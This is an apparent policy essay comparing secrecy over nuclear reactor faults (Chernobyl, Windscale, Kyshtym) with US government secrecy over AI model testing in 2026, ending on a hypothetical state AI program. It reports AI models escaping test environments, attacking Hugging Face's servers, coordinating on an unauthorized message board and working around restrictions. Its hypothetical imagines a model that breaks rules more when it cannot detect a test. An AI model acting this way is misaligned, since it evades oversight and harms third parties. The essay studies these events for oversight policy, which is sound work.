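In the table below, "documented" means officials recorded the motive in their own papers at the time. "Inferred" means critics deduced it from the timing or other circumstances. "Disputed" means an outside investigation, or someone with direct knowledge, has provided evidence against it. An agency's own denial does not make a case disputed, since agencies nearly always deny concealment.

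The only documented case predates Nixon's ban. The ban may have discouraged concealment, or only discouraged people from writing about it. The records may also still be closed. The AEC's 1947 memos came to light in a report published 48 years later, and an equally long wait for papers on the Navy's 2008 decision would last until 2056. The known delays are probably shorter than is typical, because they exclude failures that are still secret.

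| Case | Who kept it back, and the reason given | How it came out | Delay | Motive of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | AEC: national security in public, lawsuits and public opinion in private | A scientist pressed for the 1950 report, and a presidential committee found the memos | 21 years for the report, 48 for the memos | Documented |
| Savannah River incidents | Energy Department and its predecessors, perhaps local managers: no single reason | Someone gave the list to a Senate investigator | 3 years for the list, 28 for the 1960 power surge | Disputed |
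| Goldsboro crash | Air Force and AEC: nuclear weapons data are secret by law | Freedom of information request | 52 years | Inferred, on thin evidence |
| Sandia's warnings of the 1970s | Energy and Defense departments: nuclear weapons data are secret by law | Declassification request | About 40 years | No evidence either way |
| Postol's letter | Missile defence office: the attachments contained classified passages | Already public when the office classified it | None | Disputed |
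| Navy ship inspections | Navy: security, and consistency with other reports | The Navy acknowledged the rule, but the reports stayed secret | At least 3 years | Inferred |
| Nuclear inspection grades | Joint Chiefs and Air Force: grades could reveal vulnerabilities | An Air Force personnel notice revealed the rule, but not the grades | 3 months for the rule | Inferred |

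## What happened when the Soviet Union and Britain hid reactor faults?

In the American weapons cases, secrecy mostly kept information from the public and some senior officials, and it does not seem to have caused any later accident. The Soviet nuclear industry hid a fault from the people operating its reactors, and that fault probably helped destroy one of them at Chernobyl in April 1986. In 1957 Britain withheld a report on a reactor fire from the public but gave it to the organisation that ran the reactor.

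### A shutdown that could raise the power

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a large Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. Operators slowed the reaction by lowering control rods, which absorb neutrons. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the designers hung a length of it under the absorbing part of each rod. When an operator raised a rod, graphite took the place of water in its channel, which gave the rod a greater effect on the reaction.

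The graphite was shorter than the reactor's core, so when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained below the graphite. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out before much of the absorber had entered the core, and the reaction near the bottom could briefly speed up. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

The danger depended on how many rods were already in the core. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers known as INSAG-7, reprints a Soviet commission's findings on this point. With the equivalent of about 30 rods inserted, an emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly. With 15, it did little to slow it in the first six seconds, and with 7, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds.

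Steam made this worse because it absorbs fewer neutrons than water. In an RBMK, a rise in power could produce more steam, which could raise the power further. The designers had calculated that a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards showed that losing the water would instead speed up the reaction, by about five times as much as is needed to make a reactor run away.

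### The accident at Leningrad

The first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad, had a serious accident on November 30, 1975. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs it mainly from memoirs. An operator disconnected the wrong turbine, the reactor shut down, and the shift hurried to restart it. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in a core after a shutdown, so the operators broke the rules and pulled out nearly all the control rods to compensate. A small region of the core overheated, a fuel channel burst, and radioactive material escaped. Estimates of the release range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies.

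The plant belonged to the ministry that made Soviet nuclear weapons. That ministry investigated the accident itself and officially blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel. It would not let representatives of the Ministry of Power join the inquiry or even read the findings, although the Ministry of Power was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, came to the control room the day after the accident and asked to see the shift log. He could not see it because the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with anyone from the Ministry of Power.

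Some people inside the weapons ministry evidently did not believe that a faulty channel was to blame. A commission the ministry set up in 1976 recommended work on a faster emergency shutdown system, but according to the Soviet report of 1991, nobody had carried out its recommendations. The industry did add control rods to later reactors, and it told operators to shut down if the equivalent of only 15 rods remained in the core.

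The reactor's documentation did not explain what the 15-rod limit had to do with emergency shutdowns, or mention that below the limit the emergency system could raise the reactor's power instead of shutting it down. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, staff at Chernobyl and the other RBMK plants thought the limit was meant to help them keep the power even across the core.

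### A letter to the plants

Engineers measured the rod fault in late 1983 while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also measured it at Chernobyl's new fourth reactor, which later exploded.

On February 2, 1984, the institute that had designed the RBMK wrote to several research institutes and power plants about the fault. Forgotten Chernobyl, a website run by history enthusiasts, has published a translation of the letter. The mailing list identifies the secret institutes only by post box numbers, but it names Viktor Bryukhanov, the director of the Chernobyl plant.

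The letter described the mechanism accurately but was reassuring about the risk. When engineers had lowered 24 emergency rods, the reaction had sped up, but only by about 3% of what it takes to make a reactor run away. They had never seen the reaction speed up when all the rods dropped together, because in normal operation some were already partly inserted. The letter called the effect "a known phenomenon" and suggested that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the reactor's 211 rods.

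Nobody put that limit into the operating instructions. It was a weak limit anyway, since the Soviet commission later calculated that it would have let operators go down to the equivalent of three to five rods. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's physics, was more worried than the designers. It noted that an emergency shutdown at half power might speed up the reaction, and thought a fuller analysis would probably find other dangerous situations. It also wanted the designers to change the rods, which they did only after the accident.

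### April 26, 1986

On the night of the accident, Chernobyl's staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. They had planned to run the test with the reactor producing at least 700 megawatts of heat. The power fell to about 30 megawatts, and they brought it back only to about 200, with almost all the control rods withdrawn. They probably did not know how few rods remained in the core. The computer that calculated this was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

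An operator then pressed the emergency shutdown button, but nobody has established why. The rods started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the power surged. The extra heat made steam, which raised the power further, and the surge destroyed the reactor within seconds. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably a decisive factor but could not be certain what began the surge.

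The operators were partly to blame. They had run the reactor below the 15-rod limit for more than six hours the day before, and they changed the test on the spot when the power would not recover. But the Soviet commission thought they might have refused to run the reactor this way if the designers had told them why the limit mattered. This is plausible, because a tired shift may bend a rule about spreading heat evenly, but few people would carry on if they knew that their emergency button might blow up the reactor.

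### Secrecy or neglect?

Historians and investigators disagree about how much to blame secrecy for the Chernobyl accident. Yusov and colleagues call secrecy an indirect cause and put more weight on a policy of placing electricity production ahead of safety rules. Adam Higginbotham, whose book on Chernobyl they draw on, writes that the authorities covered up the Leningrad accident and did not tell staff at other plants what had really caused it. The IAEA's advisers agree that Chernobyl's staff did not know the causes of the Leningrad accident, but blame poor communication, a weak regulator and the lack of what they call a safety culture.

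The evidence for secrecy is strongest for Leningrad, where one ministry refused information to people who were about to run the same type of reactor. It is much weaker for the rod fault. The designers wrote to Chernobyl's director about it more than two years before the accident, so secrecy can't explain why the plant's instructions stayed the same. The IAEA's advisers report that it was widely believed the dangerous conditions would never arise and that the matter was apparently forgotten, which amounts to neglect.

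But secrecy probably made the neglect easier. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the weapons ministry, and no independent body could ask what had happened to the new rods. Outsiders could have helped. In August 1986 Soviet experts gave foreign scientists data on the positions of the rods before the explosion. Some Western analysts found that steam alone did not seem to explain the surge, looked for another cause, and publicly suggested the rod effect before any Soviet expert had admitted it.

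### The explosion in the Urals

The Soviet Union had already hidden a large nuclear accident. On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret plutonium plant in the Chelyabinsk region. Russian Life (2016) places the accident first in its list of major Russian nuclear accidents. It is usually called the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town, because the plant's own town did not appear on maps. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

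The CIA also kept quiet about the accident. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described it in a British magazine in 1976, and some Western nuclear officials refused to believe him. CIA files released soon afterwards showed that the agency had received reports of it years earlier. Critics suspected the agency of shielding the American nuclear industry from bad publicity. It may equally have been protecting its informants or have doubted what they told it, and the reports alone don't show why it kept quiet. American weapons plants also stored liquid waste in tanks, so some of the US government's own workers could have benefited from a warning.

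### The fire at Windscale

On October 10, 1957, less than two weeks after the Kyshtym explosion, fire broke out in a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, that made plutonium for British bombs. Staff had been carrying out a routine procedure to release energy that builds up in the reactor's graphite. Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, chaired the inquiry. His committee interviewed 37 people in nine days and reported on October 26 to the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the plant.

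Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons on November 8 that he was anxious to give it "the fullest possible information", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament. That day he published a White Paper containing a "less technical version" of Penney's report, which the committee had prepared itself. The original stayed closed until January 1988, according to the introduction to a reprint, *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

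Macmillan had more than one reason for withholding the report. According to Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a catalogue entry for a radio news report, the released papers showed that he had ordered a rewrite after warnings that the original would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. President Eisenhower had also just agreed to ask Congress to let the United States share nuclear weapons secrets with Britain again, and Macmillan feared that a frank account of mistakes at Windscale would put Congress off.

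Protecting confidence in the industry is close to concealment in the sense used here, because the Atomic Energy Authority was a government body and the report was about its failings. The diplomatic reason is harder to classify. Macmillan thought American cooperation was important to Britain's defence, so he could believe that secrecy protected national security. But it would have done so by keeping an ally from learning how well Britain ran its reactors, which Congress might reasonably have wanted to know.

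It is less clear how much the public missed. In January 1988 Michael Spicer, a junior energy minister, told Parliament that everything in the newly opened papers about the fire's causes and effects was already public (Hansard, 1988). If he was right, the White Paper had disclosed the fault itself, and Macmillan mostly suppressed criticism and detail. But Spicer's government supported nuclear power and was still withholding a few of the papers. In November 1957 a member of the House of Lords had praised the White Paper as "very frank", but he could not compare it with the original.

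Independent checking was difficult in any case. When a member of Parliament asked for an outside committee to investigate future accidents, Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority in one way or another. The same MP claimed that the people who understood the procedure had been nowhere near the plant and had to be sent for. Macmillan denied that the staff had been doing anything experimental but did not answer the claim about the experts.

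### Who could have acted on the knowledge

Britain's secrecy seems to have done little harm to reactor safety, because the Atomic Energy Authority had Penney's full report within weeks of the fire. Macmillan also appointed Sir Alexander Fleck to study the technical lessons. Fleck's committee recommended better instruments and other changes before anyone repeated the procedure in Windscale's second reactor, and the government published its report in July 1958, according to Hansard (1958). At Chernobyl the operators did not know about the reactor's faults, and the damage was far greater. Two accidents in very different reactors can't prove a general rule, but an operator who doesn't know about a fault can't avoid the conditions that trigger it. Staff in a state AI program would have the same problem if they used a model that another team had tested and weren't told about its faults.

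Hiding a danger can also directly injure the people exposed to it. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) includes the first official report to the Soviet leadership, which said there was no need to evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat. Vladimir Gubarev, who reported to the Communist Party's Central Committee on the disaster, wrote that the radiation situation there had been clear within an hour. The leadership's secret minutes for May 8 record that the health ministry had raised the permitted radiation exposure for the population tenfold. Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist and legislator who obtained the minutes, believes this explains why hospitals suddenly began discharging patients. With honest information, some residents could have left sooner or avoided contaminated milk.

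After the accident, the Soviet industry corrected the rod fault while hiding it from the rest of the world. Within about six weeks it announced changes to the other RBMKs, including keeping nearly all the control rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Yet in Vienna that August, its experts blamed an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators and did not mention the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals, who had their own anxious public to reassure, also endorsed the emphasis on human error. The IAEA's advisers revised their account in 1992, five years after a Soviet court had tried the plant's staff.

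## How secret is government testing of AI today?

Private companies build America's most capable AI models, so nobody can yet see how a state AI program would handle failures in its own models. But the federal government tests the companies' models, and since June 2026 it has kept the testing rules and most of the results secret. It has less to lose from disclosing faults than a state AI program would, because the companies built the models.

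### The June order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The process measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, roughly how well they can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above a certain threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".

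There are good reasons to keep such a benchmark secret. The tasks may contain working attacks, and a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. Even a critic quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) accepted that the benchmark might merit classification, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works."

The benchmark measures what a model can do, not whether it pursues goals its developers never intended. But a capability test can also reveal misbehaviour. If a model broke out of its test environment while an NSA tester was scoring its hacking ability, the tester would probably record the escape in the same classified file as the score.

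The order tells the agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It doesn't define "appropriate", and nobody can sue to enforce the clause because the order creates no enforceable rights. It is also unclear who decides what to share. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) interprets this as covering decisions about sharing, but it more naturally refers to deciding which models are covered. On either reading, officials could give a company the results for its own model without disclosing that a competitor's model had the same fault.

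The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A participating company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and help choose those partners. The order states that none of this authorizes a mandatory licence. It describes the benchmarking process, but not the framework, as classified, and the later dispute was largely about that difference.

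### A framework for participants only

The 60-day deadline passed on August 1. Two days later, a White House official told reporters that the framework had been complete by the deadline but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

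On August 4, White House staff went over the framework with a larger group of companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only those taking part in the process would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

Some of the contents leaked the same day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the government's review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with limited staff access and detailed logs of who used them.

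An adversary might learn something from the exact storage and access arrangements. A rival state seems less likely to benefit from knowing that the definition of a covered model is vague, though that could well embarrass the people who wrote it. But these details come from summaries by unnamed people, and the full document may contain more sensitive material.

Members of both parties in Congress had reason to want more disclosure. In August a group of senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days its policy on access to models. Their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), requested an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, as the classification rules recommend for a document that is only partly sensitive. On September 9, according to Semafor, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked for the framework to be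 released. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), praised the administration's efforts on AI and then told the president that the framework "must be public".

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued them on September 1. The defendants are the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

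Protect Democracy stated in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that it did not want classified information. It asked for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms they had agreed to and the legal authority for the arrangement, but not for the benchmark or the thresholds. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had announced in July without naming any participating company.

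On June 12 the export-control bureau issued a directive to Anthropic that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models within ninety minutes. Before the bureau lifted the restrictions on June 30, Anthropic could restore one of the models only to trusted partners that government agencies had approved. The partners' names and the criteria for choosing them are not public.

Protect Democracy also objected to the secrecy on safety grounds. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers trying to prevent a repeat could not find out whether the government tests for this kind of failure in its review, or whether its undisclosed requirements conflict with the fixes that companies were adopting. This secrecy does real harm, similar to that at the Soviet reactors, where one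 ministry's findings did not reach people running the same design. The harm has been much smaller so far, because the researchers had OpenAI's own account of the failure.

The White House science office produced the first documents quickly, releasing 132 pages by mid-September, nearly all of them blacked out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, reviewed them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) and learned little except that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

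Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint report that the two sides filed with the court on September 15. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four defendants on October 30. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which draws on the office's letter and index. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite the September agreement.

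| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model early, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified records. Exemption 3 protects material that another law keeps secret, and the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, but the index lists nothing described as such terms.

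### How good are the government's reasons?

The case for withholding the 28 messages is fairly strong. The office explained that the names of the trusted partners come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. A list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would also show a foreign intelligence service whom to attack. But the dates are awkward for the government. The first message is from June 25, five weeks before the framework's date, so officials were apparently approving early users before they had finished the rules.

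Withholding the draft order is ordinary, since agencies rarely have to release drafts that include discussions with government lawyers. But it is odd that the government cited this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Either the office found no separate legal opinion, or its search did not cover one.

Withholding the framework is the hardest decision to justify. On August 3 an official implied that it was unclassified, and less than three months later the government claimed an exemption that applies only to classified records. The official may have spoken loosely or not known how colleagues had marked the document, or someone may have classified it afterwards. The 2009 executive order on classification allows agencies to classify a document after someone requests it, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy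 head or senior classification official. A late decision could therefore be lawful, but the index entry, as Bot Mutiny describes it, gives no date for the classification.

The office's letter also leaves the level of secrecy unclear. It warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which falls between the standard wording for Secret ("serious damage") and for Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"). This is probably careless drafting, but an official who had checked the document's marking would have seen the correct phrase.

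The office also said it could not separate out and release any part of the seven pages. That is a strong claim about a document that White House staff had discussed with a roomful of companies, even if everyone there held a clearance. At least the program's voluntary nature, the 30 days and the exclusion of open models were already public.

The other exemptions are also a doubtful fit for the framework. The 2015 law mainly protects cyber threat information that companies and agencies share with each other, but officials wrote the framework themselves. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told The Daily Signal that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". His argument is strong against the claim that the framework is part of an internal deliberation, but weaker if a court accepts that the framework was a communication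 with the president.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by November 6. Courts usually defer to agencies on Exemption 1, which will help the government if a judge does rule. Protect Democracy could win on the other exemptions and still not see the framework.

Protect Democracy suspects favouritism. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, points to the administration's record of retaliating against AI companies that refused its terms. That record is a reason to want to see the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but it doesn't show that officials withheld them to hide favouritism. A wish for control seems to me a simpler explanation, because an administration that keeps its rules private can change them from one model to the next without explaining itself. The administration may also have believed that the document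 was sensitive.

### Test results that stopped appearing

Test results can reveal that a model is misaligned, which the framework can't do because it is a set of rules. The government's main testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. It evaluates models, often before their release, and used to publish some of its findings.

In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes its account. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later withheld the framework. At the time, concern was growing that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks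 or develop biological weapons.

That concern would justify withholding a good deal, such as a report that explains how testers got a model to help with a pathogen. It would not justify withholding a finding that a model had lied about its work, unless the details would help someone misuse the model. Budd, a Republican who supported the administration's security aims, asked on June 26 that CAISI still publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that its open findings helped other researchers, citing its work on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

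The pause outlasted the order's 60-day deadline. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader, that it had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff answered to the White House. Two people quoted in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said CAISI has continued testing. So the government is probably still producing findings about the most capable models, but fewer people can read them.

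At least one CAISI finding has become public. In August, Representative Ro Khanna complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI's results were "no longer being published", but in the same letter he quoted a July evaluation that CAISI had carried out with Britain's AI Security Institute (Khanna, 2026, *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*). The evaluation found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. An American agency has less control over what becomes public when it tests jointly with a foreign one. It also has little reason to hide a Chinese model's faults, so this case doesn't show how freely it would discuss those of an American model.

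None of these accounts mentions anyone classifying CAISI's reports. If officials only told staff not to publish, the section 1.7 ban on classifying to hide errors does not apply, because nobody has classified anything. Staff who disagreed would have no classification to challenge. The public could still request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency could refuse on the grounds that they were unfinished drafts.

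An earlier case shows that a safety report can be withheld without a security reason. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, helped run an exercise at a security conference in Virginia in which researchers tried to make several AI systems misbehave. They found 139 new ways to do so, including getting the systems to leak personal data, and also found weaknesses in NIST's own testing guidance. NIST finished a report on the exercise but did not publish it. Wired revealed this in August 2025, citing unnamed sources who said the agency had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

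Nobody is known to have classified the NIST report. If the sources were right, officials suppressed it to protect the agency from political trouble. That is close to concealment, although the faults were mostly in other people's products. This is the only one of these cases in which insiders, speaking anonymously, have described a motive unrelated to security.

The military and intelligence agencies will probably publish less than CAISI did. A presidential memorandum in June directed them to adopt AI rapidly for intelligence and warfare, according to *AI* (2026), the law firm Mintz's monthly report on Washington policy. When those agencies test a model for use on classified work, their existing rules will probably make much of the result secret without any new decision about AI.

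### What companies disclose about themselves

Companies have published more about their own failures than the government has about its tests. On August 26, about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report in which it reconstructed the attack, explained why the safeguards had failed and listed planned changes, including tighter limits on internet access. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that some 700 had joined the attack.

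Protect Democracy uses this as a model for disclosure, and the amount of detail is impressive. However, Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, knew that somebody had broken into its servers, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the attack secret. OpenAI also chose its investigators.

Anthropic's disclosure in October has the same limitation. The company reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, usually by working around a restriction. In July, one of them sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this unacceptable. Such a delay need not involve secrecy, because a company can't report what its monitoring missed. But here too an outsider had received the evidence, since the tip had reached the police, who filed it as spam.

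Neither case therefore shows what a company would do about a failure that left no trace outside its own computers. Companies can choose not to disclose such a failure, and most aren't subject to any equivalent of the Freedom of Information Act. They also keep secrets for the government, as several have read the framework and none has published it.

Sometimes the companies have a better reason for secrecy than the government does. OpenAI and Anthropic recently told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement of December 5 announced no pause, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat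 to the public and that the companies had restricted access to the findings. They made that decision themselves. An attack on widely used encryption is about as clear a case for secrecy as AI research has produced, and it involves something the models did well, not a failure to control them.

The government is not known to have withheld any report of a misaligned model since June. The lawsuit concerns rules, a draft order and lists of customers, and nobody outside the government can say what CAISI's unpublished reports contain. The public would have seen the same silence whether CAISI's testers had found nothing alarming or had found a model deceiving them, so the silence is not evidence for or against concealment. Protect Democracy's claim that Congress has not seen the rules either is more troubling, because legislators can read sensitive documents in private, and the administration has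 not publicly explained why they should not read the rules.

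## How would evidence of misalignment become secret in a state AI program?

The United States has no known state AI program, but the idea has had official support since 2024. That year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025, Secretary of Energy Chris Wright called the race "Manhattan Project 2". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 drew public attention to the question of nationalizing AI companies, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. There is no real case of such a program handling evidence of misalignment in its own model, but the public classification rules show what would probably happen to a hypothetical finding.

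### The finding

Testers in the program give its newest model 1,000 tasks and forbid it to use an outside network connection. Half of the tasks look like tests, with short instructions and tidy files, and the model breaks the rule in one of them. The other 500 imitate an ordinary working day, with old emails, interruptions and unfinished documents, and the model breaks the rule in 40 of them.

Apparently the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. The difference may arise only because the realistic tasks are longer and give the model more chances to go wrong, but the testers can't rule out the more worrying explanation. Their report contains the figures, the clues that seem to give a test away, their method of hiding those clues, and a list of the offices that already use the model. The program's managers read the report, decide to keep using the model with closer monitoring,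 and add that decision to the report.

### How the report becomes secret

The tester who writes the report marks it Secret because the program's classification guide, which a senior official approved a year earlier, includes the line "vulnerabilities of current models: Secret". This is derivative classification, so the tester does not separately judge whether disclosure would cause damage.

The Obama administration's order on classification also requires the tester to give the report the longest secrecy term of any of its sources. If the list of offices comes from a military document that will stay secret for 25 years, the report must stay secret for 25 years too, even if the guide set only ten for the model's faults.

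If the guide had made the testing method Secret but left the existence and rough severity of a failure unclassified, the same tester would have written an unclassified summary with a secret annex. Because the official chose the guide before anyone knew what the tests would find, it is very hard to show later that the official was hiding this particular failure. The order requires agencies to review their guides periodically, with technical experts taking part, but sets no schedule.

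If the classification guide doesn't cover a finding, a tester who thinks it needs classification must protect it as if it were already classified and send it to an agency with the authority to classify it, which has 30 days to decide. The finding therefore probably starts out secret before anyone has decided that it should be.

### Who may read it

Thousands of people might have a clearance high enough for a Secret report, but far fewer would have a need-to-know. The order requires agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions, but this helps only people whose need-to-know somebody has already accepted. The manager of the testing team might honestly think that the engineers training the next model need the fix but not the report. Those engineers could then correct the one fault they had heard about and keep the training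 method that caused it.

The offices using the model have a stronger claim to know about the fault. An agency can normally pass classified information to another agency without the consent of the one that produced it. However, the program can mark the report as requiring its consent first. It might do so to keep the testing method from spreading, but the marking would also let it decide which offices learn about the fault.

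The head of the department could restrict the report further by moving it into a special access program. Under the order, the number of people with access to such a program should be "reasonably small". Perhaps 60 people could then read the report instead of several hundred, and some of the AI program's own safety researchers might lose access.

The department head or deputy must review each special access program every year and brief the National Security Advisor on request. But an advisor who has never heard of the finding has little reason to ask. The defense committees in Congress would receive notice of the special access program, but not necessarily the report itself.

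ISOO, the oversight office, could ask to see the report. If the department thinks access would pose an exceptional risk, it has 60 days to send the president a written case for refusing. ISOO cannot see the report until the president answers, and the order sets no deadline for that answer.

A delay of a month or two matters little for a warhead design but much more for AI, because leading models depreciate within months, as Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. By the time ISOO had its answer, the program might have replaced the model with one that had the same fault.

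In an emergency, the rules let an agency head show classified information to people who are not normally eligible, if this is necessary to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The program could use this exception to call in outside experts during an attack by its own model. The exception would be harder to use for 40 broken restrictions in a test, because the danger they indicate may be serious but not imminent.

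### What the security reasons cover

An adversary who knew which clues the model uses to recognize a test could exploit the weakness by sending an office an email written to make the model conclude that nobody was watching. Pistillo and Stix (2025) warn in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* that a model that hides its real aims could mislead its government users or leak their confidential data. A fault like this in a model in use is a national security problem, so an official would have a legitimate reason to classify its details.

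The report could also reveal what the model can do. The tasks show what work the program trusts the model with, and the ability to tell a test from real work is itself notable.

The third danger is that a rival could copy the method. Before the Manhattan Project began, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. One unpublished measurement indicated that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites a history of classification that makes this case. A finding about which training methods produce deceptive models might likewise help a rival avoid a serious mistake.

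But the United States may not want a rival to make that mistake. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, believe that losing control of a sufficiently advanced AI would probably cause human extinction, whichever country built it. If there is even a modest chance they are right, Americans could benefit from a rival learning to detect the problem. The order does not require officials to weigh that benefit before classifying the method.

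Testers have another reason for discretion that nuclear engineers never had. Developers train AI models on huge amounts of published text, so a model might learn from a published report how testers disguise their tests. That is a good reason to keep the method off the internet, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a cleared inspector.

Some of these reasons apply to the imagined report much more strongly than others. The ratings below are judgements, and they would change if, for example, the model controlled a weapon.

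| Part of the report | What an adversary could gain | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Clues that give a test away | A way to make the model misbehave | Strong while the model is in use |
| Offices that use the model | A list of targets | Strong |
| Tasks and detailed scores | An estimate of the model's abilities | Strong for military tasks, weaker for routine ones |
| Method of disguising tests | Better tests of its own models | Moderate |
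| The fact that the model broke a restriction when it seemed unaware of a test | Little, without the details | Weak |
| Severity in broad terms | A rough idea of how reliable the model is | Weak in most cases |
| Decision to keep using the model | Knowledge that the fault may still be there | Moderate until the program repairs it, then weak |

A competent intelligence service would look for the weakness even if the bare fact stayed secret. This weakens the best objection to releasing it, which is that release would encourage adversaries to look. Researchers have also already published examples of models hiding their aims in controlled experiments, as Pistillo and Stix note, so one more example would not surprise anyone.

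The decision to keep using a model with a known fault is harder to classify honestly. Announcing it would help an attacker until the fault was repaired. It would also embarrass the managers more than anything else in the report, since they made that choice themselves. They could tell cleared legislators at once and the public after the repair, with very little loss of security.

### Why nobody has to lie

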